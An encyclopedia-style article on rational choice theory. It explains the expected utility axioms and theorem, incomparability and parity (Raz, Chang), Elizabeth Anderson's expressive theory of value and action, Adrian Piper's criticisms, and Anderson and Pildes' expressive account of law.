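# Expressive and pluralist theories of rational choice

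## The maximizing model of rational choice

Expressive and pluralist theories of rational choice are philosophical accounts of what makes a choice reasonable. They took shape from the 1980s onward, largely in the work of the philosophers Joseph Raz, Elizabeth Anderson and Ruth Chang, who reject different parts of the maximizing model. On this model, which dominates economics and has wide support in philosophy, a rational agent ranks all her options on one scale and chooses the highest.

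Much of the model's importance comes from how many things economists use it for. Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, noted that they use the concept of preference as the basis for theories of how individuals behave, how well off they are, and what it is rational for them to do. The third use is at issue here. A person can prefer what is bad for her, and she can act against her own preference, so an account of rational choice need not depend on the theories of behavior and welfare.

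### Preferences and the four axioms

The model starts from a comparison, A ≽ B, which means that the agent finds A at least as worth choosing as B. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them (A ~ B) when both hold. Indifference is therefore a judgment that the two options are equally worth choosing, and an agent who has reached no judgment is not indifferent. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction.

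Options include gambles. The expression {pA, (1 − p)B} stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, and the prizes may themselves be lotteries. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published axioms for preferences over such lotteries in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives a version that amounts to the following.

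- Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that B ~ {pA, (1 − p)C}. Some mixture of the top and bottom options is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if {pA, (1 − p)C} ≽ {pB, (1 − p)C}. Mixing both options with the same third thing, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

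How strong the completeness axiom is depends on what a preference is. Economists who hold the revealed preference theory identify preferences with choices, and an agent always ends up choosing something, so the axiom is trivially satisfied. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which makes completeness a demanding requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It is not obvious that a rational person must rank these outcomes. Many decision theorists concede this and, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that she could fill in the missing judgements without violating transitivity or any other requirement.

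Transitivity looks safer, though the moral philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned it too. Suppose that speed stands out when one compares a first car with a second, safety when one compares the second with a third, and beauty when one compares the first with the third. The second may then be no worse than the first, and the third no worse than the second, while the third is worse than the first. John Broome, who defends the axiom, replies that the desirability of a fully described option cannot depend on what it is compared with. The money pump argument offers a practical defence. An agent with cyclic preferences would accept a series of swaps, each acceptable to her on its own, and end up paying to get back what she had at the start.

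People tend to resist continuity when they think about catastrophes. Many say they would not accept any risk of death, however small, for ten dollars. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

The best-known problem for independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. Lottery 1 pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest, while lottery 2 pays $2,400 on every ticket. Lotteries 3 and 4 are the same as 1 and 2 except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing in both. Many people prefer 2 to 1 and also prefer 3 to 4. No utility function allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires the reverse. People still dispute whether this counts against those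 who have these preferences or against the axiom. Allais's puzzle depends on risk, however, while the cases that interest Raz and Chang arise between two sure things, so the relevant axiom there is completeness.

### The expected utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the following. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are lotteries, which the laws of probability reduce to simple ones. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a real number to each outcome, such that for any two lotteries L and M

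L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) is the expected utility of a lottery that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, and so on. Any other function that does the same work has the form a·u + b with a greater than 0. Temperature behaves the same way: Celsius turns into Fahrenheit when one multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32.

The proof goes roughly as follows. For each outcome x, continuity guarantees a chance u(x) such that the agent finds x for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with chance u(x) and the worst otherwise. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble does not change how good she finds the lottery. Only the best and worst outcomes then remain as prizes, and the total chance of the best is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), the lottery's expected utility. Between two gambles on the same two prizes, she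 prefers the one with the larger chance of the better prize, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility. The proof also relies on completeness and transitivity, because without them she would have no single ranking for expected utility to represent.

The theorem derives utilities from preferences, so it does not imply that the agent calculates anything or has an inner quantity that u measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two views of what utility is. Psychological realists think that it corresponds to something real, such as strength of desire or perceived goodness, while formalists think that it is only a convenient way to write preferences down. The theorem is compatible with both views. Its historical appeal came partly from assuming so little about the mind. Ordinalist economists had argued for giving up numerical utility altogether. According to *Belief, Desire,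 and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more than an order of preference, and von Neumann later rediscovered the idea.

The utility numbers also do not measure absolute utility, because their zero point and unit are conventions, and they do not allow comparisons between people. Two people may have identical preferences over every lottery on three holidays, while one regards the top choice as a dream come true and the other regards it as the least bad option.

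### One calibration, and its indifference to ends

Suppose that an agent ranks A over B and B over C, and that one wants to know how far up the scale B lies. Offer her a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with chance p and C otherwise. When p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when p is close to 0 she takes B. Say that she is indifferent at p = 0.7. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, which is allowed because the two end points are conventions. Then

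u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

With A at 30 and C at 20, the same answer would put B at 27, still seven tenths of the way from C to A. We can also use her answer to predict choices she has not yet been offered. For example, she might have to choose between an even chance of B or C and a 0.4 chance of A with C otherwise. With A at 1 and C at 0, the first has expected utility 0.35 and the second 0.4, so she will choose the second if she satisfies the axioms.

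The procedure did not depend on what A, B and C were. They might be a week in the mountains, a week by the sea and a week at home, or a rival's ruin, his mild embarrassment and his success, or three sizes of a heap of pebbles that the agent wants, for no further reason, to be large. As long as she can answer the question about chances, and answers it consistently with her other preferences, she gets her 0.7 and meets the model's standard of rationality. That standard is formal, requiring only that preferences and choices fit together. It does not cover substantive rationality, which also concerns the ends and attitudes themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly calls the theory a minimal account of rationality, one that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. This neutrality does not by itself establish the bolder thesis that any degree of intelligence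 can go with any goal, which is a claim about what agents are possible.

The model is neutral about an agent's attitudes as well as her ends. It represents everything she cares about through her preferences, so a friend's recovery and a better dinner are ranked on the same scale. Defenders see this as a strength because the model then fits saints and misers alike. They can add that outcomes may include any fact about the agent's situation that matters to her, so "maximizing" implies neither greed nor concern for consequences in a narrow sense. A critic who rejects the model must therefore show either that rational agents can violate its axioms or that a correct list of preferences still omits something on which rationality depends.

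### When no single number fits

The agent might instead have no answer when the chance of A is between 0.5 and 0.8. She still takes B when the chance is below 0.5 and the lottery when it is above 0.8. In between, she has thought about the choice, and neither option seems better to her, nor do they seem equal.

No single utility for B fits her preferences. Suppose we assign B an intermediate utility of 0.65. She would then strictly prefer the lottery at 0.7 and strictly prefer B at 0.6, but she has neither preference. She would also be indifferent at 0.65, but she is not, because raising her chance of A to 0.66 does not make her prefer the lottery. Every other number between 0.5 and 0.8 fails in the same way. A number outside that range contradicts a preference she does have. If u(B) were 0.4, for example, she would take the lottery at 0.45, where she in fact takes B.

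Two options form a preferential gap when an agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, so that slightly improving one does not settle the choice. The gap violates completeness, and also continuity, because there is no chance at which she is indifferent. An obvious repair is to describe her with a set of utility functions, one for each value of u(B) in the range.

A defender of the model may answer that the chooser does have a precise ranking but hasn't discovered it. She can then treat B's utility as uncertain, assign probabilities to its possible values and maximize expected utility. That reply is plausible for someone who has never tasted the two dishes she is choosing between. It is weaker when the chooser still can't rank the options precisely after learning more about them. Much of the disagreement between the model's defenders and critics is about whether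 such cases are common, or exist at all.

### One value or many, and two kinds of failure to measure

The gap may be there because A and B are good in different ways. Value monism is the view that there is one ultimate value, and value pluralism is the view that there are several, which don't reduce to one another or to a higher value that contains them all. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, describes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself for us, as the oldest monist theory of welfare. W. D. Ross was a pluralist about what makes the world good, and listed virtue, knowledge, deserved pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure and pain according to desert. But listing many goods doesn't make someone a pluralist. If she names ten good things and holds that all ten are good because rational people aim at them, Heathwood counts her as a monist, since she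 explains the value of each in the same way.

Heathwood also describes a more radical pluralism, on which goods differ in the kind of goodness they have. Friendship is valuable in a friendship-like way and achievement in an achievement-like way, with no common currency. He raises a doubt about whether this view is coherent, since if both make a life go better, then making a life go better seems to be a common currency.

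Preferences can be complete or incomplete under either monism or pluralism. A pluralist can hold that knowledge and pleasure are distinct values and still rank every combination of the two. Even a monist who values only pleasure may be unable to rank some pleasures against others. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, for example, thought it absurd to claim that the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony is some multiple of the pleasure of a good cigar.

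Brentano's remark also conflates the lack of a common unit with the lack of any comparison. Chang separates the two in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. Two items are incommensurable when no cardinal unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable when no positive value relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", holds between them. A positive relation describes how the items compare, so "is not better than" does not count, since it only rules out one way they could compare. Chang adds that every comparison is made in some respect, which she calls the covering consideration. For example, cheese is better than chalk with respect to taste.

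The word "incommensurable" goes back to Greek geometry, which supplies the clearest case of comparison without a common unit. If some length fitted exactly m times into the side of a square and n times into its diagonal, Pythagoras's theorem would give n² = 2m². No positive whole numbers satisfy this, because the factor 2 occurs an even number of times in n² and an odd number of times in 2m². So for the Pythagoreans, who had only ratios of whole numbers, the side and the diagonal shared no measure, yet the diagonal is plainly longer. The real numbers now let us say that the diagonal is √2 times the side, but it remains true that the lack of a common unit does not entail incomparability. Chang's evaluative example is justice and mercy. There may be no unit that measures both, but a state's policy of proportionate punishment still does more for its legitimacy than a traffic warden's kindness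 over one parking ticket. Incomparability does entail the lack of a common unit, since items that share a unit can always be compared by it.

Incomparability is a more serious problem for the model than incommensurability. Chang holds that incommensurability already undermines expected utility theory, because the theory presupposes cardinal measurement. That is right if utility is meant to measure how much value the options have. But a formalist can reply that the theorem derives its unit from the agent's rankings of lotteries rather than assuming one, and that an agent who thinks justice and mercy have no common measure can still rank lotteries. This reply does not work for incomparability. If an agent's preferences follow her judgements of what is better, and two options are incomparable, she cannot rank them.

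Raz and Anderson often write "incommensurable" where they mean incomparable, which has made the literature harder to follow. Of the three, Raz challenges completeness most directly. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports it, is a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they do not seem equal either, since a slightly improved legal career would still not beat the musical one. Raz concludes that the careers cannot be compared. Chang accepts the example but rejects the conclusion. She disputes the underlying assumption that "better", "worse" and "equal" are the only ways in which two things can compare, and thinks there is a fourth, parity. Anderson also denies that all goods are comparable, but she mainly objects to the model's neutrality. On her account, people have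 reason to love some things, respect others and merely use others, and an action is rational when it adequately expresses the attitudes its objects call for. A theory that records only how much an agent prefers one thing to another therefore leaves out what makes the action rational.

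## Why different goods call for different attitudes

Anderson's complaint that the maximizing model ignores attitudes rests on her account of goodness in the first chapter of *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She proposes that to judge something good is to judge that it is proper to value it, meaning that valuing it makes sense.

The proposal belongs to a wider tradition, covered in the entry *Value* in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, which holds that a valuable thing is one that it is fitting to favor. Franz Brentano, who made the remark about the symphony and the cigar, thought that good things are exactly those it is correct to love. Anderson revises this view by treating correctness as rationality, so that to ask whether a thing is good is to ask whether it makes sense to value it. She also holds that there are many kinds of love, and that some ways of valuing are not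 love. She calls the result a rational attitude theory of value.

### Valuing a thing and judging it good

Anderson holds that to value something is to have a complex of favorable attitudes toward it, governed by standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. Parents who love their children are normally happy when the children succeed and alarmed when they are hurt. They notice what the children need, take their welfare seriously when they make decisions, and want to act in ways that express their care. Strongly preferring a child's safety is only part of loving the child, so a father who always paid for the best doctors but felt nothing when his daughter recovered would lack much of that love.

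Valuing a thing also differs from judging that it is valuable. Someone may laugh at a racist joke and then feel embarrassed because she judges that it did not merit laughter. Someone else may see that a joke is funny but be too depressed to laugh. Both can criticize themselves because their responses do not match their judgements about the right response. So on Anderson's view, each attitude can be right or wrong about its object, a question that the maximizing model does not cover.

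Anderson ties this to the ordinary words people use for good things. If coziness is a real value, to call a bedroom cozy is to say that the room meets a standard, and that meeting it makes it sensible to feel snug there. More generally, if F is a way of being genuinely valuable, "x is F" entails that x meets the standard F and merits valuing because it does. In her view, people defend their valuations by giving one another reasons, and they aim at a common point of view from which each could come to share the others' valuations and, on reflection, endorse them. A valuation makes sense if people would endorse it from that hypothetical point of view. She does not think that standards such as coziness come from science or from a special moral sense.

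Some ways of valuing something do not require it to meet a standard of this sort. People do not admire musicians who lack skill and dedication, but parents can love an infant whatever its qualities, even if its face is ugly. They may rave that Melissa has her father's eyes without thinking that such eyes deserve it. Love therefore differs from admiration both in how it feels and in whether its object has to earn it.

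A person can also value one thing because she values another. Anderson's example is an ugly, useless gift that someone treasures because a loved one gave it. Anderson counts the gift's value as extrinsic, though it isn't a means to anything. If the giver and recipient became enemies, it would make sense for the recipient to stop cherishing it. It is hard to say exactly how valuing a thing for itself differs from valuing it because of something else. According to *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, neither the valuer's beliefs nor her emotional dispositions distinguish the two satisfactorily.

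### Goods that differ in kind

Anderson is a pluralist in two ways. She holds that things meet many different standards, such as being tasty, honorable or informative, and that people value things in many different ways. She thinks the second claim is more basic because it explains the first. People need many standards to make sense of their many responses. For example, things that delight our senses often don't merit our respect. She argues that if people tried to understand themselves through a single standard, they would lose the means to tell their own emotions apart and be left with only "pro" or "con".

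That argument shows what people would lose by thinking as monists, but it does not refute monism. A hedonist could agree that respect and delight are different responses and still hold that each is fitting because of the pleasure it brings. Anderson could answer that someone who respected a colleague only for the sake of pleasure would not really be respecting him. The dispute then depends on whether an attitude is partly defined by the reasons for it, and Anderson thinks it is.

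Anderson calls these different ways of caring modes of valuation. They include love, respect, appreciation, consideration and use. Someone who appreciates a painting learns to notice its subtle qualities and is appalled if it is damaged. Respect, in the sense Anderson takes from Kant, means treating someone only on principles he has sufficient reason to accept, so only rational beings can receive it. Consideration extends to creatures that cannot weigh principles but whose interests matter for their own sake. To use a thing is to make it serve one's own purposes. Goods therefore differ in how people should value them as well as in how much.

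Suppose a warehouse owner keeps a dog to deter thieves, a family keeps another as a companion, and neither would sell for less than $5,000. The two dogs are equal on a scale of willingness to pay, but the warehouse owner values his for its use and may sensibly treat it much as people treat market goods. According to *Anderson's criticism of markets*, a Pomona College handout, people properly produce, distribute and enjoy such goods in ways that are impersonal, egoistic and exclusive. The norms for these goods also cater to wants, whatever the reasons behind them, and dissatisfied customers are expected to switch sellers rather than argue for change. By these norms, the owner should replace the dog when an alarm does the job better for less, and keeping it out of sentiment would be a mistake. Starving it would also be a mistake, but only because a weak dog guards badly.

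The family should not regard an equally good dog as a replacement. *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life* (Anderson, 2005) helps to explain why other ways of treating a dog are also inappropriate. People find it hard to keep an animal as a companion while seeing it as dinner, so they extend to pets the taboo on eating one another. Spray-painting graffiti on a dog's fur would outrage us because it makes the dog a figure of ridicule. Dressing and spoon-feeding a dog would also mock it, although the same acts protect the dignity of a patient with advanced dementia. So loving the dog more does not make it fitting to treat it more like a person.

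However, the warehouse owner has less freedom in how he values the dog than the comparison suggests. Anderson holds that people who bring an animal into human society, where it cannot feed itself, owe it food and protection, and that failing to provide them is cruel. The owner may therefore use the dog, but he may not value it only for its use. Without this limit, a person could escape any norm by choosing a more detached attitude. The appropriate way of valuing something depends partly on what it is and on the person's existing relationship to it.

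### Ideals

There are far more worthy objects than one life has room for, so Anderson does not expect everyone to value everything in every fitting way. What a person should care about depends on her ideals and on her relations to others, for example as a daughter or a business partner. An ideal, in Anderson's sense, is a conception of the kind of person one ought to be. A connoisseur's ideal requires her to be appalled when someone damages a great painting, and a union activist's ideal requires him to feel an injury to one member as an injury to all. People take pride in living up to their ideals and feel shame or guilt when they fail.

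She uses ideals to distinguish value from importance. A thing has value if anyone in suitable circumstances could rationally value it, and it is important to a particular person if it makes sense for that person, given their history and character, to care about it. Two people may rightly adopt ideals that no one person could combine, so the value of medicine and music does not imply that both people have the same reason to pursue each.

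Anderson also uses ideals to distinguish two kinds of wanting. Someone who likes to linger on the telephone may wish she didn't, because it spoils her evening. She could just as well decide to take her evenings more slowly, without thinking any less of herself. But if she upholds an ideal of integrity and finds herself pandering to other people's opinions, she can't resolve the conflict by giving up the ideal, since from her own point of view that would make her base. Anderson calls the goods in the first case weakly valued and those in the second strongly valued. The distinction isn't about how strong the desire is, because a person could badly want physical comfort and still think no worse of herself if she stopped wanting it.

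Calling something an ideal does not endorse it. Anderson's examples of shared ideals include both racial purity and living in harmony with nature. Whether her theory can exclude the ugly ones is a separate question.

### Norms that other people uphold

The most contested part of the theory is its claim that valuing depends on other people. *Making Sense of Value*, the philosopher Adrian Piper's 1996 review of the book, focuses on Anderson's statement that each way of valuing is open to a person "only in a social setting that upholds norms" for it. Anderson gives the example of honor. A person cannot honor anyone if no one around her treats any gesture, form of address or ceremony as honoring.

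The norms can vary widely. The Greeks and the Callatians honored their dead fathers with different rites, and each people may have found the other's horrifying. A writer on the weblog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2015) compares asking which rite is correct to asking whether English or French is the correct language. On that view, the symbols of respect appear to be mere social constructs, but the duty to show respect is not. Anderson can agree that no particular rite is necessary. But she also claims that people could not have the attitude at all without some shared practice, and the comparison with languages does not establish that.

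### Piper's objections

Piper accepts much of the book, including its attack on cost-benefit analysis, and directs her criticism at these foundations. She first complains that Anderson never defines an attitude, and describes it only as an expressive state that norms partly constitute. If every mental state counted as an attitude, and each necessarily showed itself in a particular bodily change, as turmoil might in rapid breathing, it would be pointless to call an expression inappropriate, since the person could not have expressed the state otherwise. She adds that not all mental states show, because growing up largely consists in learning to keep thoughts and desires to oneself. Piper therefore recommends a narrower conception, on which an attitude is an emotional response, or a disposition to one, that arises partly from the person's beliefs and perceptions about the object. It must show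 in some way, however slight, but need not show in any particular way.

This repair leaves out too much for Anderson's purposes. She says that attitudes involve judgement, conduct and ways of structuring deliberation as well as feeling. The warehouse owner and the family differ as much in what they would consider doing as in what they feel. Piper's version also keeps a necessary link between emotion and outward signs, which fits badly with her point about concealment. A better answer is that an attitude is a pattern across a person's feelings, thoughts and actions, and any one of these may be missing on a given occasion. Anderson's wording allows this, since she says that loving parents are "normally" happy at their children's success.

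Piper next objects that people can value something without managing to express it. She agrees that someone who really values a thing is disposed to act accordingly, but she denies that failing to do so proves they don't value it. She describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her what looks like a ring box. Inside is a ceramic pin with a clown's face. The woman is shocked, and the man smiles uncomfortably. Perhaps he meant to offer himself as a clown, or to say that he loves the clown in her. He plainly values her but lacks the social resources to show how. Piper adds that honor is a misleading example, because honoring someone is a public performance, more like promising than admiring.

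Anderson published a reply in the same issue of *Ethics*, and her book already contains material for one. Her statement about social settings concerns what a person is capable of, so it need not mean that each act of valuing must succeed in communicating itself. Similarly, people can mumble or talk to themselves in a language only because the language exists. The man with the clown pin lives among people who give rings and jokes to those they love, and his gift goes wrong only because those customs exist. On this reading, the theory allows for people who value things shyly or clumsily. But this claim is weaker than the one Piper attacks, and Anderson sometimes writes as if she wanted the stronger one, as when she requires valuations to "express and thereby communicate" the importance of their object.

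The weaker claim still has trouble explaining new ways of valuing. Anderson says that if a society lacks the norms its members need to express valuations they endorse on reflection, they should invent those norms. Piper replies that the valuations must then exist before the norms, so having them cannot depend on the norms. Anderson could say that people build new ways of valuing out of old ones, as a couple who reject the customs of marriage still draw on shared ideas of love and loyalty. But she would then be conceding that a mode of valuation can exist before there are norms for that particular mode, which she had denied.

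Finally, Piper asks whether an attitude has to make sense to others to make sense at all. She notes that Anderson sometimes treats an attitude as making sense if one can explain it intelligibly, and sometimes only if there is good reason to have it. Anderson's official test, endorsement from the common point of view, belongs to the second use. Piper imagines a man who was raised in one culture, lives in a second and works in a third. All three have shunned him, and he knows each better than its own members do. He values solitude and confrontation with mortality, which all three cultures count as reasons against a way of life. He doubts that their members could ever grasp his reasons and sees no point in trying to persuade them. Yet he can explain his values, and they are not foolish.

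Much of this case is compatible with Anderson's theory. Her test is hypothetical, so the unresponsiveness of three actual communities does not settle it. Her norms for the discussion include that no competent person is left out, that all have equal authority to criticize, and that there are ways to bring in new kinds of reason. Because she distinguishes value from importance, people can also endorse his love of solitude without taking it up themselves. Piper's telling gives readers enough to see the point of his values, which suggests that those values could pass her test. The difficulty comes from another norm, that people work from reasons they already share. If he shares too few with everyone else, the discussion cannot start, and it seems wrong to conclude that he therefore fails to understand himself.

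Piper also objects that Anderson makes self-understanding depend on endorsing or reforming one's attitudes, although some faults can never be corrected and most people cannot even keep to a low-cholesterol diet. This objection is less damaging, because Anderson's first norm is to acknowledge that one's actual attitudes may never match the rational ones. The woman who laughed at the racist joke understands her laughter well enough when she sees it as a lapse.

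Piper replaces the common point of view with three conditions. A person's unusual values are rational if his experiences explain them, if he can cite them as reasons for what he does and feels, and if they and the experiences behind them are coherent. These conditions let an outsider's values count as rational, but a bigot whose upbringing explains his contempt could meet them too. Piper accepts that rational values may be morally unacceptable. Anderson's test is more demanding, though according to a 1995 review of *Value in Ethics and Economics* in *Hypatia*, it cannot rule out racism as neatly as she sometimes implies.

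## Rational action as the expression of attitudes

Anderson's theory of value is about which attitudes make sense. A theory of rational choice must also explain how an attitude bears on what a person should do. Anderson holds that a rational action adequately expresses attitudes that make sense, and she and the legal scholar Richard Pildes later worked out how this happens. In their 2000 article *Expressive Theories of Law*, they begin with individual conduct and then argue that much of American constitutional law depends on what the state's actions express.

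### How an attitude supplies reasons

Anderson and Pildes explain how the parts of an attitude, which are dispositions to notice, feel, deliberate and act, work together. A mother who loves her toddler notices that he is poking a key into an electrical outlet. She is alarmed, and her alarm makes this stand out from everything else in the room as a threat to him. She treats the threat as an urgent reason to stop him, and pulls him away. A bored babysitter might see the same thing and carry on reading. Anderson and Pildes think people need emotions for this, and cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's view that people without emotions cannot deliberate rationally because they cannot focus on the important features of their situation.

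To express an attitude through action, on this account, is to act on the reasons that the attitude provides. A norm for expressing an attitude is therefore a rule about reasons, which they write as follows:

Take (or do not take) goal G as a reason for doing A.

Norms can supply reasons, as the norms of parental love make a child's need a reason to look after him. They can also exclude reasons. The norms of democratic equality, for example, forbid a legislature to treat the subordination of a racial group as a reason for classifying people by race. An excluding norm keeps a goal from having any influence on one choice, although the goal may properly influence others. In the maximizing model, whatever an agent cares about normally affects her ranking of options by some amount.

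An expressive theory needs two parts, one about which attitudes to hold and one about how to act on them. Practical reason leaves many attitudes optional, such as friendship with a particular colleague, but it still sets standards. Anderson and Pildes think it irrational to befriend an evil person, for example. Morality is stricter. Kantians require respect for everyone, while defenders of an ethics of care require love and concern for people with whom one has special ties. Anderson and Pildes fit both views into this two-part structure, so the structure alone does not determine which attitudes are right.

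### The means-end test

Anderson and Pildes judge an action by asking whether a person with rational or morally right attitudes would accept goal G as a reason to do act A. They illustrate the test with three cases adapted from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard.

| Act | Goal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Staying away from one's mother in the hospital | To avoid giving her an infection | Permissible, or even required |
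| Staying away from one's mother in the hospital | To spare oneself unpleasantness | Arguably wrong |
| Not watching television | To spare oneself unpleasantness | Permissible |

It is callous for a son to take his own comfort as a reason not to visit his mother in the hospital, because a son who cared about her would not accept that reason. The fault is in acting on that reason in this situation. Staying away is not wrong in itself, since a contagious visitor may have to do it, and neither is wanting to spare oneself unpleasantness, which is a perfectly good reason to leave the television off.

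The outcomes in these cases also differ, so they might explain the verdicts just as well. The son who stays away for his own comfort leaves his mother lonely, the contagious son protects her from something worse, and nobody suffers when a television stays off. Holding the outcome fixed separates the two explanations. Suppose the contagious son gives no thought to infecting his mother and stays away because hospitals depress him. She is as safe, and as lonely, as if he had stayed away for her sake. Anderson and Pildes agree that a contagious son ought not to visit, because he has an obligation not to endanger her, but this son's reason is as callous as if he were healthy.

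A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can accept all this and conclude that the son did the right thing but is not a very nice man. The disagreement is about what counts as the action. Anderson and Pildes hold that people identify actions by the intentions behind them as well as by bodily movements. Someone who burns a piece of paper may be tidying his desk, but if the paper is his draft card and he is at an antiwar rally, he is expressing outrage at the draft. On this view, the two sons who stay away for different reasons do different things.

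People who follow an expressive theory do not aim to express their attitudes. A benevolent woman's goal is that someone else does well, not that she is benevolent. Anderson and Pildes compare expressive norms to the rules of grammar, which people follow when they speak without trying to maximize the number of grammatical sentences in the world. A maximizer might try to count proper expression as another good to produce, perhaps using what the philosopher Robert Nozick called symbolic utility, but that would turn the norm into a goal.

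Consequences still matter in this theory. People show love and respect largely by pursuing what is good for others, so someone who disregarded the results of her actions would be failing to care. For Anderson and Pildes, results matter because the people they affect matter, and the relevant results are the ones that would concern anyone who cared rationally about those people.

Whether an action expresses the right attitude also depends on more than the agent's sincere intentions. Teenagers who honk a car horn late at night only to call a friend are still inconsiderate, because they do not treat the neighbors' peace and quiet as a reason to stop. A reviewer may read a novel in the most simple-minded way possible because she has contempt for its author without realizing it. A visitor from another culture may not know that failing to shake someone's hand is disrespectful.

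The visitor fits the means-end test less well than the others. The teenagers and the reviewer overlook reasons that a considerate or respectful person would have noticed, but the visitor may have the right attitudes and simply not know the local custom. One can rescue the test by imagining a respectful person who knows the custom. But then a person's action can express disrespect he does not feel, and it is hard to see why that would make him irrational rather than unlucky.

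### Outcomes, frames and the past

In the maximizing model, an agent ranks outcomes or lotteries over outcomes. Anderson thinks that most states of affairs have only extrinsic value. As Piper quotes her, it makes sense to value most of them "only because" it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things they involve. A daughter's recovery matters to her father because she matters to him. Her recovery, like the ugly gift from a friend, is not a means to something else, but its value depends on her value.

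Christopher Bennett (2022) writes in *Could There Be Expressive Reasons?* that Anderson calls her account "dual ended" because a person who aims at some result also expresses an attitude toward the values at stake. Expressing that attitude can limit how he pursues the result. Suppose a man could keep a friend happy by lying to her about her husband's affair. If her happiness were valuable on its own, it would be at least one reason to lie. But on Anderson's view, her happiness is worth pursuing because she is worth caring about, and a friend who respected her might not accept her happiness as a reason to deceive her.

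However, an agent could value every outcome for someone else's sake and still rank them all, as the maximizing model requires. The extrinsic value of outcomes is a problem for the model only if it also restricts how she may bring them about.

Anderson also thinks that the framing of a decision matters. Decision theorists generally hold that redescribing the same options should not change a rational person's choice. In the expressive theory, how a person understands her situation helps determine which reasons apply. Anderson and Pildes give an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. After a snowstorm, several neighbors start to dig out their street. They may coordinate, so that nobody blows snow onto a patch that someone else has cleared, but each can still stop when she likes. If they then agree to clear the street together, each owes it to the others to continue. Her options are the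 same as before, but she now decides as one of "us". Other considerations can override this obligation, and people often go back to deciding as individuals. Anderson and Pildes think that this return to individual decisions is why rational choice theory is often helpful when cooperation breaks down.

A shared frame can also exclude reasons. The members of a block association might all dislike one resident but agree, for the sake of neighborliness, that personal dislikes should not influence what the association does. They then invite him to the block party, so the association acts in a friendly way toward him even though none of its members likes him.

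The neighbors' agreement is a fact about the past. Piper quotes Anderson's claim that what it makes sense to do now "essentially depends" on what one has done before. For example, a person has reason to apologize because she did wrong, even if nothing good will come of it. Maximizers usually care about the past only insofar as it affects the future, which is why economists advise people to ignore money they cannot recover.

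*Internalism* about rationality supports the economists. On the modest version in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, a person behaves rationally when she does what makes the most sense from her own perspective. What she did or cared about last week is not part of her present perspective, so it cannot affect what is rational for her now. Anderson can accept much of this argument. If a woman values her friend and remembers that he helped her, her present gratitude makes his past help a reason to thank him. The two views differ if she has forgotten. An internalist will find nothing irrational in her not thanking him, but by a public standard of expression she may be as thoughtless as the teenagers with the horn. Her thoughtlessness still looks more like a failure of friendship than of rationality.

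### Expression, cause and communication

For Anderson and Pildes, an action or statement expresses a state of mind when it manifests that state. Expression helps make the state real, so a father who never treats his daughter's interests as reasons for helping her does not love her. It also lets both the person who has the state and others recognize it. Expression can go well or badly; an infatuated man, for example, may court someone so clumsily that he drives her away.

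Causing and expressing are different relations. Musicians can play music that expresses sadness without being sad. A law that denies black people the vote expresses contempt, even if none of the lawmakers who passed it feel contempt and all of them are pandering to white voters. Conversely, excitement causes some people with narcolepsy to fall asleep, but their sleep does not express excitement.

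Expressing a state of mind also differs from communicating it. To communicate it, a person must intend that others recognize it by recognizing that very intention. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to get away with a purse, but she does not mean to tell anyone. This distinction gives Anderson a better answer to Piper than the one in the book. The man who gave the clown pin failed to communicate his love, but the candlelit dinner still expressed it.

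Matthew Adler, another legal scholar, criticized expressive theories of law in the same journal in 2000. As Anderson and Pildes report his argument, he assumes that actions have meaning in the way that sentences do, so actions not meant to communicate have no meaning. He then lists the factors that might plausibly make an action right or wrong, such as welfare and desert, and finds that almost none of them, apart from the duty not to lie, concerns communication. If he is right, a law's meaning hardly ever affects whether the law is wrong.

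Anderson and Pildes reply that this is not their theory. Expressing an attitude partly means putting it into practice, and people can claim an attitude without doing so. A judge might tell a vicious criminal that the state condemns his crime and then release him without punishment, and the public would rightly think the judge did not mean it. Similarly, a state that put up signs saying "Jews are welcome here" at public restrooms might express unease about Jews rather than welcome. They also think Adler was wrong to look for expression among the moral factors, which is like deciding that multiplication is irrelevant to mathematics because it is not on a list of the kinds of number. Expressive norms govern how people take welfare, desert and other factors into account.

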